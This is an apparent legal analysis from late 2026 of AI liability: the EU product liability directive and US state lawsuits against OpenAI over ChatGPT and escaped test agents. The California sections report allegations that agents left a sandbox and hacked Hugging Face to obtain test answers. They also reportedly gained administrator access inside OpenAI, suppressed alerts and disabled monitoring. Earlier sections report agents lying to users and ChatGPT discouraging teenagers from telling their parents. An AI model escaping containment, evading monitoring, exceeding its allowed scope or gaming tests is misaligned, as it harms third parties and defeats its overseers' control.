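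If the court accepts that a chatbot's advice can reveal a defect, it must decide how safe the chatbot should have been. The test is the safety that the public at large is "entitled to expect", or that the law requires. This helps Anna somewhat more than a test based on what people actually expect, because a company can't lower the standard just by having a well-known flaw. The advertisement for dependable health answers counts in her favour. The warning in the terms of service doesn't excuse the company, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

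But the public is hardly entitled to a chatbot that never makes a mistake. The directive does not specify an acceptable error rate, and a court might treat a chatbot that gets one dose in 50 wrong differently from one that gets one in a million wrong. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expected that courts would have to work out when software errors justify compensation. The court could reduce Anna's award if it found that she was careless not to call her pharmacist.

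### Risks that nobody could have known about

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew, which narrows the defence.

Anna's company could not use this defence for hallucinations, because researchers had described them long before 2027. It also couldn't argue that it had never measured its dosing errors, since a test would have revealed them. The directive therefore partly corrects the incentive to avoid testing that the accuracy cases create. Avoiding tests gives the company no defence, although it may still leave Anna with less evidence.

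The defence is more useful for behaviour that first appears in a new kind of model, but it may not last. The directive refers to knowledge at launch "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", while a recital mentions only the period of control. On the recital's wording, a company that keeps running a model after researchers publish a way to detect its defect would lose the defence for later injuries. It is less clear whether unpublished findings inside a rival laboratory would count as accessible knowledge.

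Member states may depart from this rule. Lanphear and colleagues reported that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. The same unforeseeable chatbot failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Under the directive, courts could have ordered AI companies to disclose evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), the claimant would have had to show that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage.

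This would have helped people whom strict product liability leaves out. Strict product liability doesn't cover a hospital that carelessly relies on a chatbot, for example, because the hospital is not the manufacturer, and a business that loses money can't claim under the product rules at all. Both kinds of case now depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records. The February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) noted that the proposal's prospects had already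 looked poor.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). That is a weak reason for withdrawing it, because without the directive member states keep their different negligence laws.

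### Which countries have passed their laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product liability directive into national law, and many will be late. In September, Lanphear and colleagues counted three member states that had finished and twelve with draft laws. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since passed its law (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Sweden plans to start applying its law after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

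| Country | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law on 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Amended its Civil Obligations Act on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026, and the official gazette published it on 27 October |
| Sweden | A committee backed the bill in November 2026, with a proposed start on 1 January 2027 |
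| Austria | Only a ministry draft existed on 4 December 2026 |

The delay matters to injured people because a directive generally doesn't give one private party rights against another until national law does. If Anna lived in Vienna and Austria had not yet put the directive into national law, she would have to sue under the existing Austrian statute. A judge would have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allowed. If that was not enough, she could try to recover her loss from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

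## The state consumer protection suits over ChatGPT

The European directive and the families' suits compensate individuals after an injury. A US state can sue on behalf of all its residents, and can combine product liability with its law on unfair and deceptive practices. Florida filed such a suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says Florida was the first state to sue the company, and mentions a continuing criminal investigation connected with the Florida State University shooting.

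### Ten counts from one set of facts

The Florida Attorney General sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint sets out its facts in 171 paragraphs, and each of its ten counts bases a different legal claim on them. The table shows how each count uses the allegation that OpenAI spent a week testing GPT-4o when it needed months.

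| Count | What Florida has to show | How it uses the week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | The conduct offends public policy and is immoral or substantially injurious | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI | Same allegation, in the same words |
| 3. Deceptive practices | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers | OpenAI led people to believe that its testing was adequate |
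| 4. Unfair use of children's data | OpenAI broke the federal children's privacy law | None |
| 5. Negligence | OpenAI failed to take proper care and so caused harm | A careful company would have tested more |
| 6. Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded an exceptional danger | Altman pushed the launch through without enough safety review |
| 7. Design defect | ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect, or more dangerous than useful | Following its scientists' advice to test would have made ChatGPT safer |
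| 8. Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of risks and gave no adequate warning | Little, though more tests might have revealed the risks |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made a false claim about teenagers' safety, and consumers relied on it | Little |
| 10. Public nuisance | The conduct harmed public health or annoyed the community | It counts as part of the conduct in counts 1 to 9 |

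If a judge rejects one claim, the same evidence can still support another. The claims also lead to different remedies. Florida seeks civil penalties and damages under its unfair and deceptive practices law, and the gross negligence and product liability claims could add punitive damages. The nuisance claim could lead to a money award and a court order to end the harm.

Some of the suits' legal labels fit the alleged conduct badly. Florida's own definition of an unconscionable practice requires one-sided contract terms. The state objects that ChatGPT's terms are take-it-or-leave-it, but so are the terms of nearly every online service. Its other objections, that OpenAI misled users and left out safety features, are not about contract terms.

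Florida's design defect claim is vague about what OpenAI should have built. The state suggests a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint" and says OpenAI should have kept its safety research teams. An engineer can't test either suggestion, but could test the Raines' more specific proposal to stop a conversation after repeated warnings from OpenAI's own software.

Public nuisance is the least predictable claim. Florida defines it broadly enough to cover almost any widely used product that hurts people, but courts elsewhere have resisted such a broad reading. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products.

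### OpenAI's statements and the facts against them

The deception count depends on what OpenAI told the public. Florida quotes or describes these statements, among others:

| What OpenAI said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. It gave the team 1 to 2 percent and later dissolved it. |
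| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version doesn't check ages. Parents get alerts only if the family has linked accounts, and then only in "limited situations". |
| Its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems | OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in a week, and its own preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". |
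| ChatGPT can help to run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage a user's healthcare | The advertisements don't mention errors. Courts have fined lawyers who relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. |

The claim about teenagers looks the most promising for Florida. It is about safety, OpenAI addressed it to parents, and "by default" suggests that a parent doesn't have to do anything. But some of the evidence is old. In research published in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, staff at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT gave them plans for drug use and extreme diets after a brief warning. Florida will need tests of the version OpenAI was advertising when it made the claim.

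The claim that safety is "core to our mission" is much harder to attack. A judge may well treat it as opinion, since no test can show how central safety is to a company. Florida's best reply is that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it. Jan Leike, who led the safety team that OpenAI dissolved, told the board that the company put products and revenue first and AI capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". If other internal documents support his account, Florida has evidence that OpenAI didn't believe the claim. Florida would still have to show that the claim affected what consumers chose, and few people choose a homework tool based on its maker's mission statement.

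Florida's complaint says that OpenAI falsely represented its testing as adequate, but it doesn't quote an advertisement that mentions testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a specific written commitment, though hardly any consumers have read it. OpenAI could also argue that the framework's requirement didn't apply because it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk.

The most measurable statement in the complaint is OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. The claim resembles Workado's accuracy figure, and a state could ask for the results behind it. Florida barely contests it and instead cites a study in which about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors. That study covered several companies' chatbots and did not concern data science.

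Florida also alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by using "I" and emotional language. This claim goes further than the FTC's accuracy cases, in which the deception was always in the advertising. Judge Conway accepted a similar claim in Garcia's case, but the Characters there had said outright that they were real people. Most users who read "I'm happy to help" know that a machine produced it.

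The evidence of harm is uneven too. For suicide and violence, Florida relies on individual cases, mostly from the families' suits, where each side's claims can be checked against the chat logs. For example, Florida writes that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide, while OpenAI says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. These claims could both be true if ChatGPT recommended help and then continued the discussion. For "cognitive decline", Florida relies on a study of brain activity during essay writing that had only 54 participants. A court would need much better evidence to conclude that ChatGPT is causing cognitive decline in Florida's teenagers.

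### The claim against Sam Altman

Nine of the ten counts name Altman as well as OpenAI. The exception is fraudulent misrepresentation.

To hold an executive personally liable under Florida's unfair and deceptive practices law, the state has to show that he took a direct part in the conduct, as a Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008). The complaint therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If emails or witnesses confirm that he overruled them, he would have difficulty arguing that he was not directly involved.

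Much of the rest is about his character. Florida cites the disputed user numbers of the start-up he ran before 2012, and the OpenAI board's decision to fire him in November 2023 for not being "candid" with it. Courts generally don't let a party prove misconduct by showing that someone has behaved badly before. Florida's account of what he told the board is more relevant. In December 2022 he allegedly assured board members that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them. This helps to show what he knew, but the statute protects consumers, not directors, so Florida would still have to connect the allegation with what the public heard.

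Altman lives in California, so he can also argue, as the founders of Character Technologies did, that a Florida court has no authority over him. Florida anticipates this argument and says that he directed and profited from conduct that reached Floridians.

Holding Altman personally liable matters even though OpenAI has far more money than he does. A company can treat a penalty as a cost that its shareholders bear, but an order against Altman would bind him personally and give him a reason to listen the next time a safety team asks for more time.

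### What counts as a violation

Florida asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but doesn't say how the court should count them. The total depends almost entirely on that:

| If each violation is... | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| a child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 20,000 | $200 million |
| a Florida user who saw a misleading claim | 2 million | $20 billion |

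The numbers of children and users are illustrative, based on Florida's allegation that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state and tens of thousands under 13. A judge can award less than the maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably rule out the last figure. But OpenAI has to negotiate without knowing which row applies, which gives the state a lot of leverage before it has proved its case.

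### The request to stop new models

OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court. Florida's claim about children's data relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to get parents' consent before knowingly collecting data from children under 13. Florida had deliberately used COPPA only as a measure of what is unfair under state law. It called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

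Florida's suit against OpenAI went to Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026), which sent it back to state court in September 2026. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal court had no jurisdiction, and federal law did not displace the state claims so completely as to turn them into federal ones. OpenAI can still argue before the state judge that COPPA overrides the claim about children's data, because that argument is separate and easier to make.

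On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. The complaint had asked the court to end deceptive practices and protect children's data. The motion went much further. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, listed the main requests:

- OpenAI may not develop new models without independent safety guardrails.
- It may not let minors in Florida use ChatGPT, or collect data from children under 13 without parental consent.
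- It may not misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy.
- ChatGPT may not use human-like features such as first-person language, or prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had called for this sort of restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". The argument is clever, but a company can support a rule for its whole industry without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue.

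Before granting a temporary injunction, Florida courts normally consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, whether money would be an adequate remedy, and what the public interest requires. The requests about minors follow fairly naturally from the complaint, but the request about new models doesn't. Florida supported that request by citing incidents in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and attacked the coding service RubyGems, among others. The Hugging Face breach came to light in July, after Florida had filed its complaint, which was about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A judge may reasonably ask how an agent hacking another company bears on whether ChatGPT is safe for a 15-year-old, and tell Florida to amend its complaint first.

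The wording of the injunction Florida wants is also a problem. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's demand for "third-party approved safety guardrails". An injunction has to specify in reasonable detail what the defendant must not do, because a court can punish disobedience. Somebody would have to decide who the third party is, what standard it applies, and whether a small update to an existing model counts as development. The court would also be restricting work that OpenAI does mostly in California.

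As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on the motion.

### The eight suits of October 2026

News reports say at least eight states sued over ChatGPT in October, but list only seven that filed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eighth is Iowa, whose attorney general the reports also quote. Florida had sued earlier, which brings the total to nine, and California followed in November with a suit centred on agents that escaped OpenAI's testing.

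The October suits repeat much of Florida's case. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The suits also cover the agents, which Florida had added only in its motion. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported allegations that OpenAI's models had hacked into other companies, lied to human users and written themselves new instructions. The states say OpenAI could foresee these risks and misled people into thinking it tested its products adequately.

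The suits treat a loss of control as a question of honesty, so a state doesn't have to prove that an escaped agent injured a consumer if it can prove that OpenAI misled consumers about its testing. It does have to show that the agents' behaviour matters to people who use ChatGPT. Idaho went furthest and described "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". This is an unusual claim in a consumer protection suit, because a state could not realistically collect penalties of $10,000 per violation after such a collapse.

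Arizona's suit illustrates the older allegations. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office presents it as a case about the safety of ChatGPT. Arizona says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. This complaint is more specific than Florida's objection to first-person language. Investigators can search conversations for this behavior and count how often it happens, and parents would want to know about it.

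Arizona's consumer fraud statute also suits the case because it covers concealing important facts as well as making false statements, and it applies whether or not anyone was misled. If OpenAI's records show that the company knew ChatGPT was discouraging teenagers from talking to their parents and intended users to rely on its silence about this, Arizona wouldn't need to identify a teenager harmed by that silence.

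The eight states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. This matters little for penalties, which punish past conduct, but it could make an injunction harder to get, because a judge will want to know what the product does now. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer. They have some support from Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, which reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

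### Companion chatbots and the FTC's inquiry

States had already sued over chatbots that people use for companionship. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Despite Character Technologies' bankruptcy, Kentucky can still seek an order about how the company treats children on its app, because bankruptcy law lets states keep enforcing their safety laws. But to collect money, Kentucky would have to wait with the other creditors, which is one reason OpenAI is a more attractive defendant than a small company.

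The FTC chose to study the problem first. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Snap, to report on how they test companion chatbots, limit children's use and make money from users' attention. More than a year later, it does not seem to have published its findings or brought a case based on them. The FTC has taken longer before. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company could replace its model many times.

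### What Meta's settlement suggests

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by "nearly every state" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The $18 billion total is a limited guide to any one suit against OpenAI, because it covered nearly the whole country. An even split among 50 states would come to $360 million each. The total is also modest for Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 and takes in $18 billion in less than five weeks. The design changes may well matter more, because Meta has to apply them to its products even if people then spend less time on them.

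Meta took almost three years to settle after more than 40 attorneys general sued it in October 2023, and by August 2026 it had also lost the K.G.M. verdict. OpenAI has not yet faced a jury over ChatGPT, and nine states have less bargaining power than nearly all the states together. However, Meta could blame some of the harm on what its users posted, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers.

The settlement bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has accepted expensive safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to adopt them too. States could use this incentive to change practices across an industry without a new statute, though any competitor that hasn't been sued can still refuse.

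### OpenAI's answer and court-ordered design

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and they average less than 15 minutes a day on it. OpenAI also says it is reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the incident of July 2026.

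The average doesn't measure the states' main concern, which is heavy use by some teenagers. If one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, this would add only three minutes to the daily average. OpenAI could publish how many teenagers use ChatGPT for more than, say, three hours a day, which would be much more informative.

OpenAI also wants "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry" instead of rules for one company. That is partly self-interest, but lawsuits against one company do have a real weakness. If Florida wins and minors there can't use ChatGPT, many will use another company's chatbot, which may have weaker protections. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, arguing that no law exempts AI and that companies must comply with existing laws. EPIC is right, but that doesn't settle what a court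 should order once a company has broken the law.

Courts may be bad at designing software. Under Florida's proposed ban on first-person language, a judge would have to distinguish between ChatGPT describing itself and ChatGPT writing for a user, such as a student who needs a job application letter in the first person. OpenAI would probably argue that limiting either would restrict speech. A ban on prolonging conversations has a similar problem. If a patient asks about her methotrexate and the chatbot asks whether her doctor prescribed it weekly, the question prolongs the conversation but might keep her out of hospital.

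This is a better argument against detailed design orders than against the suits themselves. A court could order OpenAI to stop claiming that teenagers are safe by default unless it has tests to support the claim, much as the FTC did with Workado. It could also require an outside expert to check how often ChatGPT discourages teenagers from talking to their parents, and let the company's engineers decide how to reduce that number. Detailed product changes are easier to agree on in a settlement, where the company can point out what won't work before anyone signs.

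## California v. OpenAI: consumer law applied to loss of control in testing

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. It is mainly about OpenAI's escaped agents, which the October suits had raised as one of many complaints about ChatGPT. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. The state relies on its unfair competition statute and on public nuisance law, both much older than language models.

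OpenAI had not answered in court by November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's first filing may not come until mid-December. No judge seems to have ruled in the case yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their abilities accurately. OpenAI had told the agents running on these models to hack, but not to attack another company, and they were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company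 that hosts open-source AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

California alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). They carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

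The state describes similar attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. It says another group of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing.

That figure doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. An agent that reads one page behind a paywall and a group of agents that takes over a company's servers would each count as one incident. OpenAI says that most of the cases it has identified were low severity, with little or no impact. The state can't easily rebut this without a description of each incident, which it says OpenAI has refused to provide. But even 80 harmless escapes would be awkward for a company that had told the public its testing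 was secure.

### Why the state used older laws

A California statute in force since January 2026 requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. KQED explained that this covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under that statute to report the Hugging Face attack.

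The unfair competition statute has no such threshold. It prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice, and each of the three words is a separate ground:

- **Unlawful.** The state can borrow a violation of almost any other law and treat it as unfair competition. The AI statute might serve here after all, because it also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. California alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.
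- **Unfair.** California courts have used several tests. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, some ask whether it offends a policy found in existing law, and some apply the three-part federal test from Section 5.
- **Fraudulent.** Despite the name, the state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive. It has to show that members of the public were likely to be misled, and it doesn't need to find anyone who relied on the statement or lost money.

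As in Anna's case, the result of the usefulness test depends heavily on how the state describes the practice. "Testing whether a model can hack" is very useful, since a developer that skips this test may unknowingly release a dangerous model. "Running that test where hundreds of agents can leave without anyone noticing" has almost no benefit beyond saving time and money. California's case is much stronger if it challenges only the containment, not the testing. Its complaint doesn't always separate the two. For instance, California objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while it experiments, although some tests are impossible with the safeguards on.

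### What OpenAI said about its testing

The fraud claim depends on assurances that OpenAI gave about its research. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports some of the later passages of the complaint, which help match these assurances with the state's evidence.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California says happened |
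|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs, for weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from getting out and doing damage | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI lost control over 80 times |
| It ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight | It heard about the attack from the victim, and reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
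| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections during training and experiments, and went ahead despite evidence that its containment was too weak |

The claim about oversight looks the strongest. A company that watches its experiments constantly should not need another company to tell it about an attack that lasted more than two days. Ignoring the earlier signs would be worse conduct than missing them, but either would contradict "constant oversight" equally.

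The October report is weaker evidence. It shows that agents could switch off monitoring, but California would have to connect this with what was true when OpenAI made its assurances. The removal of safeguards is weaker still, because OpenAI can argue that "appropriate" safeguards for a hacking test differ from those for a public chatbot.

The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will matter a lot. California will want to quote statements of fact, such as "We test our models in secure environments," which one escape could disprove. A stated aim, such as "We are working to make our test environments secure," would be less useful to the state because OpenAI could have pursued it honestly and failed.

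OpenAI could also argue that remarks about research are not advertising. California law is unusually favourable to the state on this point. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a case about Nike's public denials that its suppliers mistreated their workers, the Supreme Court of California held by four votes to three that a company's factual statements about its own operations can be commercial speech when it addresses them to likely buyers. By the same reasoning, a claim about how a laboratory contains its agents can presumably mislead someone who buys a ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI would answer that it wrote about sandboxes for researchers and governments, not for customers.

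### Who is responsible when an agent breaks in

Hacking another company is a crime, but the "unlawful" ground would be hard to prove because hacking laws apply to people who act intentionally or knowingly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The words "causes to be accessed" fit a company whose agents did the breaking in, but the state would still need to prove knowledge, and OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until it was over.

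Bot Mutiny reported that a legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under the computer crime statute over Hugging Face, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled on who is responsible under hacking law when an AI agent acts. The court's reasoning could influence the judge in San Francisco, but state courts don't have to follow it, especially when interpreting a California statute with different wording.

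In many disputes about agents, the user who assigned the task and the developer who built the agent can blame each other. The Hugging Face attack had no outside user. OpenAI built the models, chose the task and ran the agents on its own systems. Bonta pressed this point at his press conference, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

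California's legislature seems to agree with him. A statute in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it is less clear that it applies when the state is the plaintiff.

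None of this would matter much if California won on unfairness or nuisance, because neither claim requires proof that OpenAI knew about any particular break-in.

### Models that nobody had bought

California alleges that the agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. This would be a serious problem for a strict product liability claim, because that law covers products a company has put on the market. It probably helps explain why California's complaint has no such claim.

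The unfair competition statute refers to business acts, not sales. The state will likely argue that OpenAI trains and tests models to sell them, so the testing is part of its business. OpenAI could reply that this reading brings everything a company does under consumer law. That is largely true, and California courts have long accepted it, applying the statute to many kinds of business conduct that harm the public, whether or not the harm came through a purchase.

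The lack of a sale helps the nuisance claim. When states sued the makers of opioids and guns, the companies argued that they had lost control of the product once they sold it, and that doctors or criminals did the harm. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma cited that lack of control as one reason for overturning the opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The argument is weaker for OpenAI because it never handed its agents to anyone else.

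### Victims who were not customers

Hugging Face's servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had never published anything about safety. The damage therefore did not happen because Hugging Face believed something OpenAI had said about sandboxes, and OpenAI will probably try to use this in its defense.

California can answer that it is alleging two separate wrongs, neither of which has to have caused the other. The fraud claim is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public, and the unfairness and nuisance claim is that it endangered other people's computers. As in the October suits, though, the state must show that customers would care about the assurances.

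The incident inside OpenAI may be more useful here than the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the company behind Anna's chatbot had promised that it tested its models securely, and experimental agents then gained administrator-level access to its critical systems. Anna, who had told the chatbot about her arthritis and medication, would have good reason to care whether those agents could have reached her messages. A hospital or law firm using the service would care even more. The state would have to find out which systems the agents reached and what was on them.

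### Harm that came from research

OpenAI's more sympathetic argument is that it was trying to find out how dangerous its models were. If a failed safety test leads to a lawsuit, other developers may run fewer tests or disclose less about them.

The usual reply in negligence law is that a good purpose doesn't excuse carelessness. A laboratory that studies a virus to develop a vaccine still has to contain the virus. The comparison works fairly well because in both cases the property that makes the research worthwhile also makes it dangerous, and everyone involved knows this beforehand.

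The two sides will also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". California says it was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A general warning proves little, since a company can believe that AI will one day be used for hacking without expecting a particular test of its own to go wrong. The alleged signs of escape in the weeks before the attack are much better evidence. If OpenAI's logs show that somebody saw those signs and let the experiment continue, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

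### How the court counts violations

The unfair competition statute allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. As in Florida's case, the total depends on what counts as one violation, but here the possible units differ even more. The number of misled users in the last row is only an illustration.

| If each violation is... | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
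| a loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| an agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| an action the agents took against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million |
| a user misled about OpenAI's testing | 10 million | $25 billion |

Headwaters Wire reported that California wants the penalty from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so every figure could double.

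OpenAI would pay almost nothing for the 80 incidents, while the statements about them could in theory cost it 125,000 times as much. A developer that lost control just as often but had never promised the public anything would face only the smaller penalties. This is a strange way to penalize a danger, but it follows from using a statute that legislators wrote for dishonest sellers.

California courts have had to decide how to count violations in earlier cases of misleading sales and marketing. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the Supreme Court of California counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims, regardless of how many false claims the salesperson made. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual brochures, leaflets and sales contacts, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each.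 In 2022 an appeals court removed the penalties for sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the salespeople said in them, and upheld the remaining $302 million.

That last point affects the $25 billion figure. Using ChatGPT does not show that someone read about OpenAI's sandboxes, so the state would need evidence of how many users did. Records of visits to the relevant web pages might provide it. If 100,000 Californians had opened those pages, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. The judge would then have to set an amount for each violation, considering how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were and how much OpenAI can afford.

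The state also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate. An unreleased model earns nothing, so the state would have to estimate how much sooner OpenAI could sell its next model because it had cut corners on containment.

### What the subpoenas obtained

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The office sued 47 days later, partly because of OpenAI's response. According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew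 about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

The state learned how many times OpenAI had lost control, or at least a minimum number, but not what happened each time. It does not seem to have obtained the internal documents it would need most, such as alerts from the weeks before the attack, messages between the staff who saw them, and records of any decision to carry on. Without these, the claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly" rests largely on inference.

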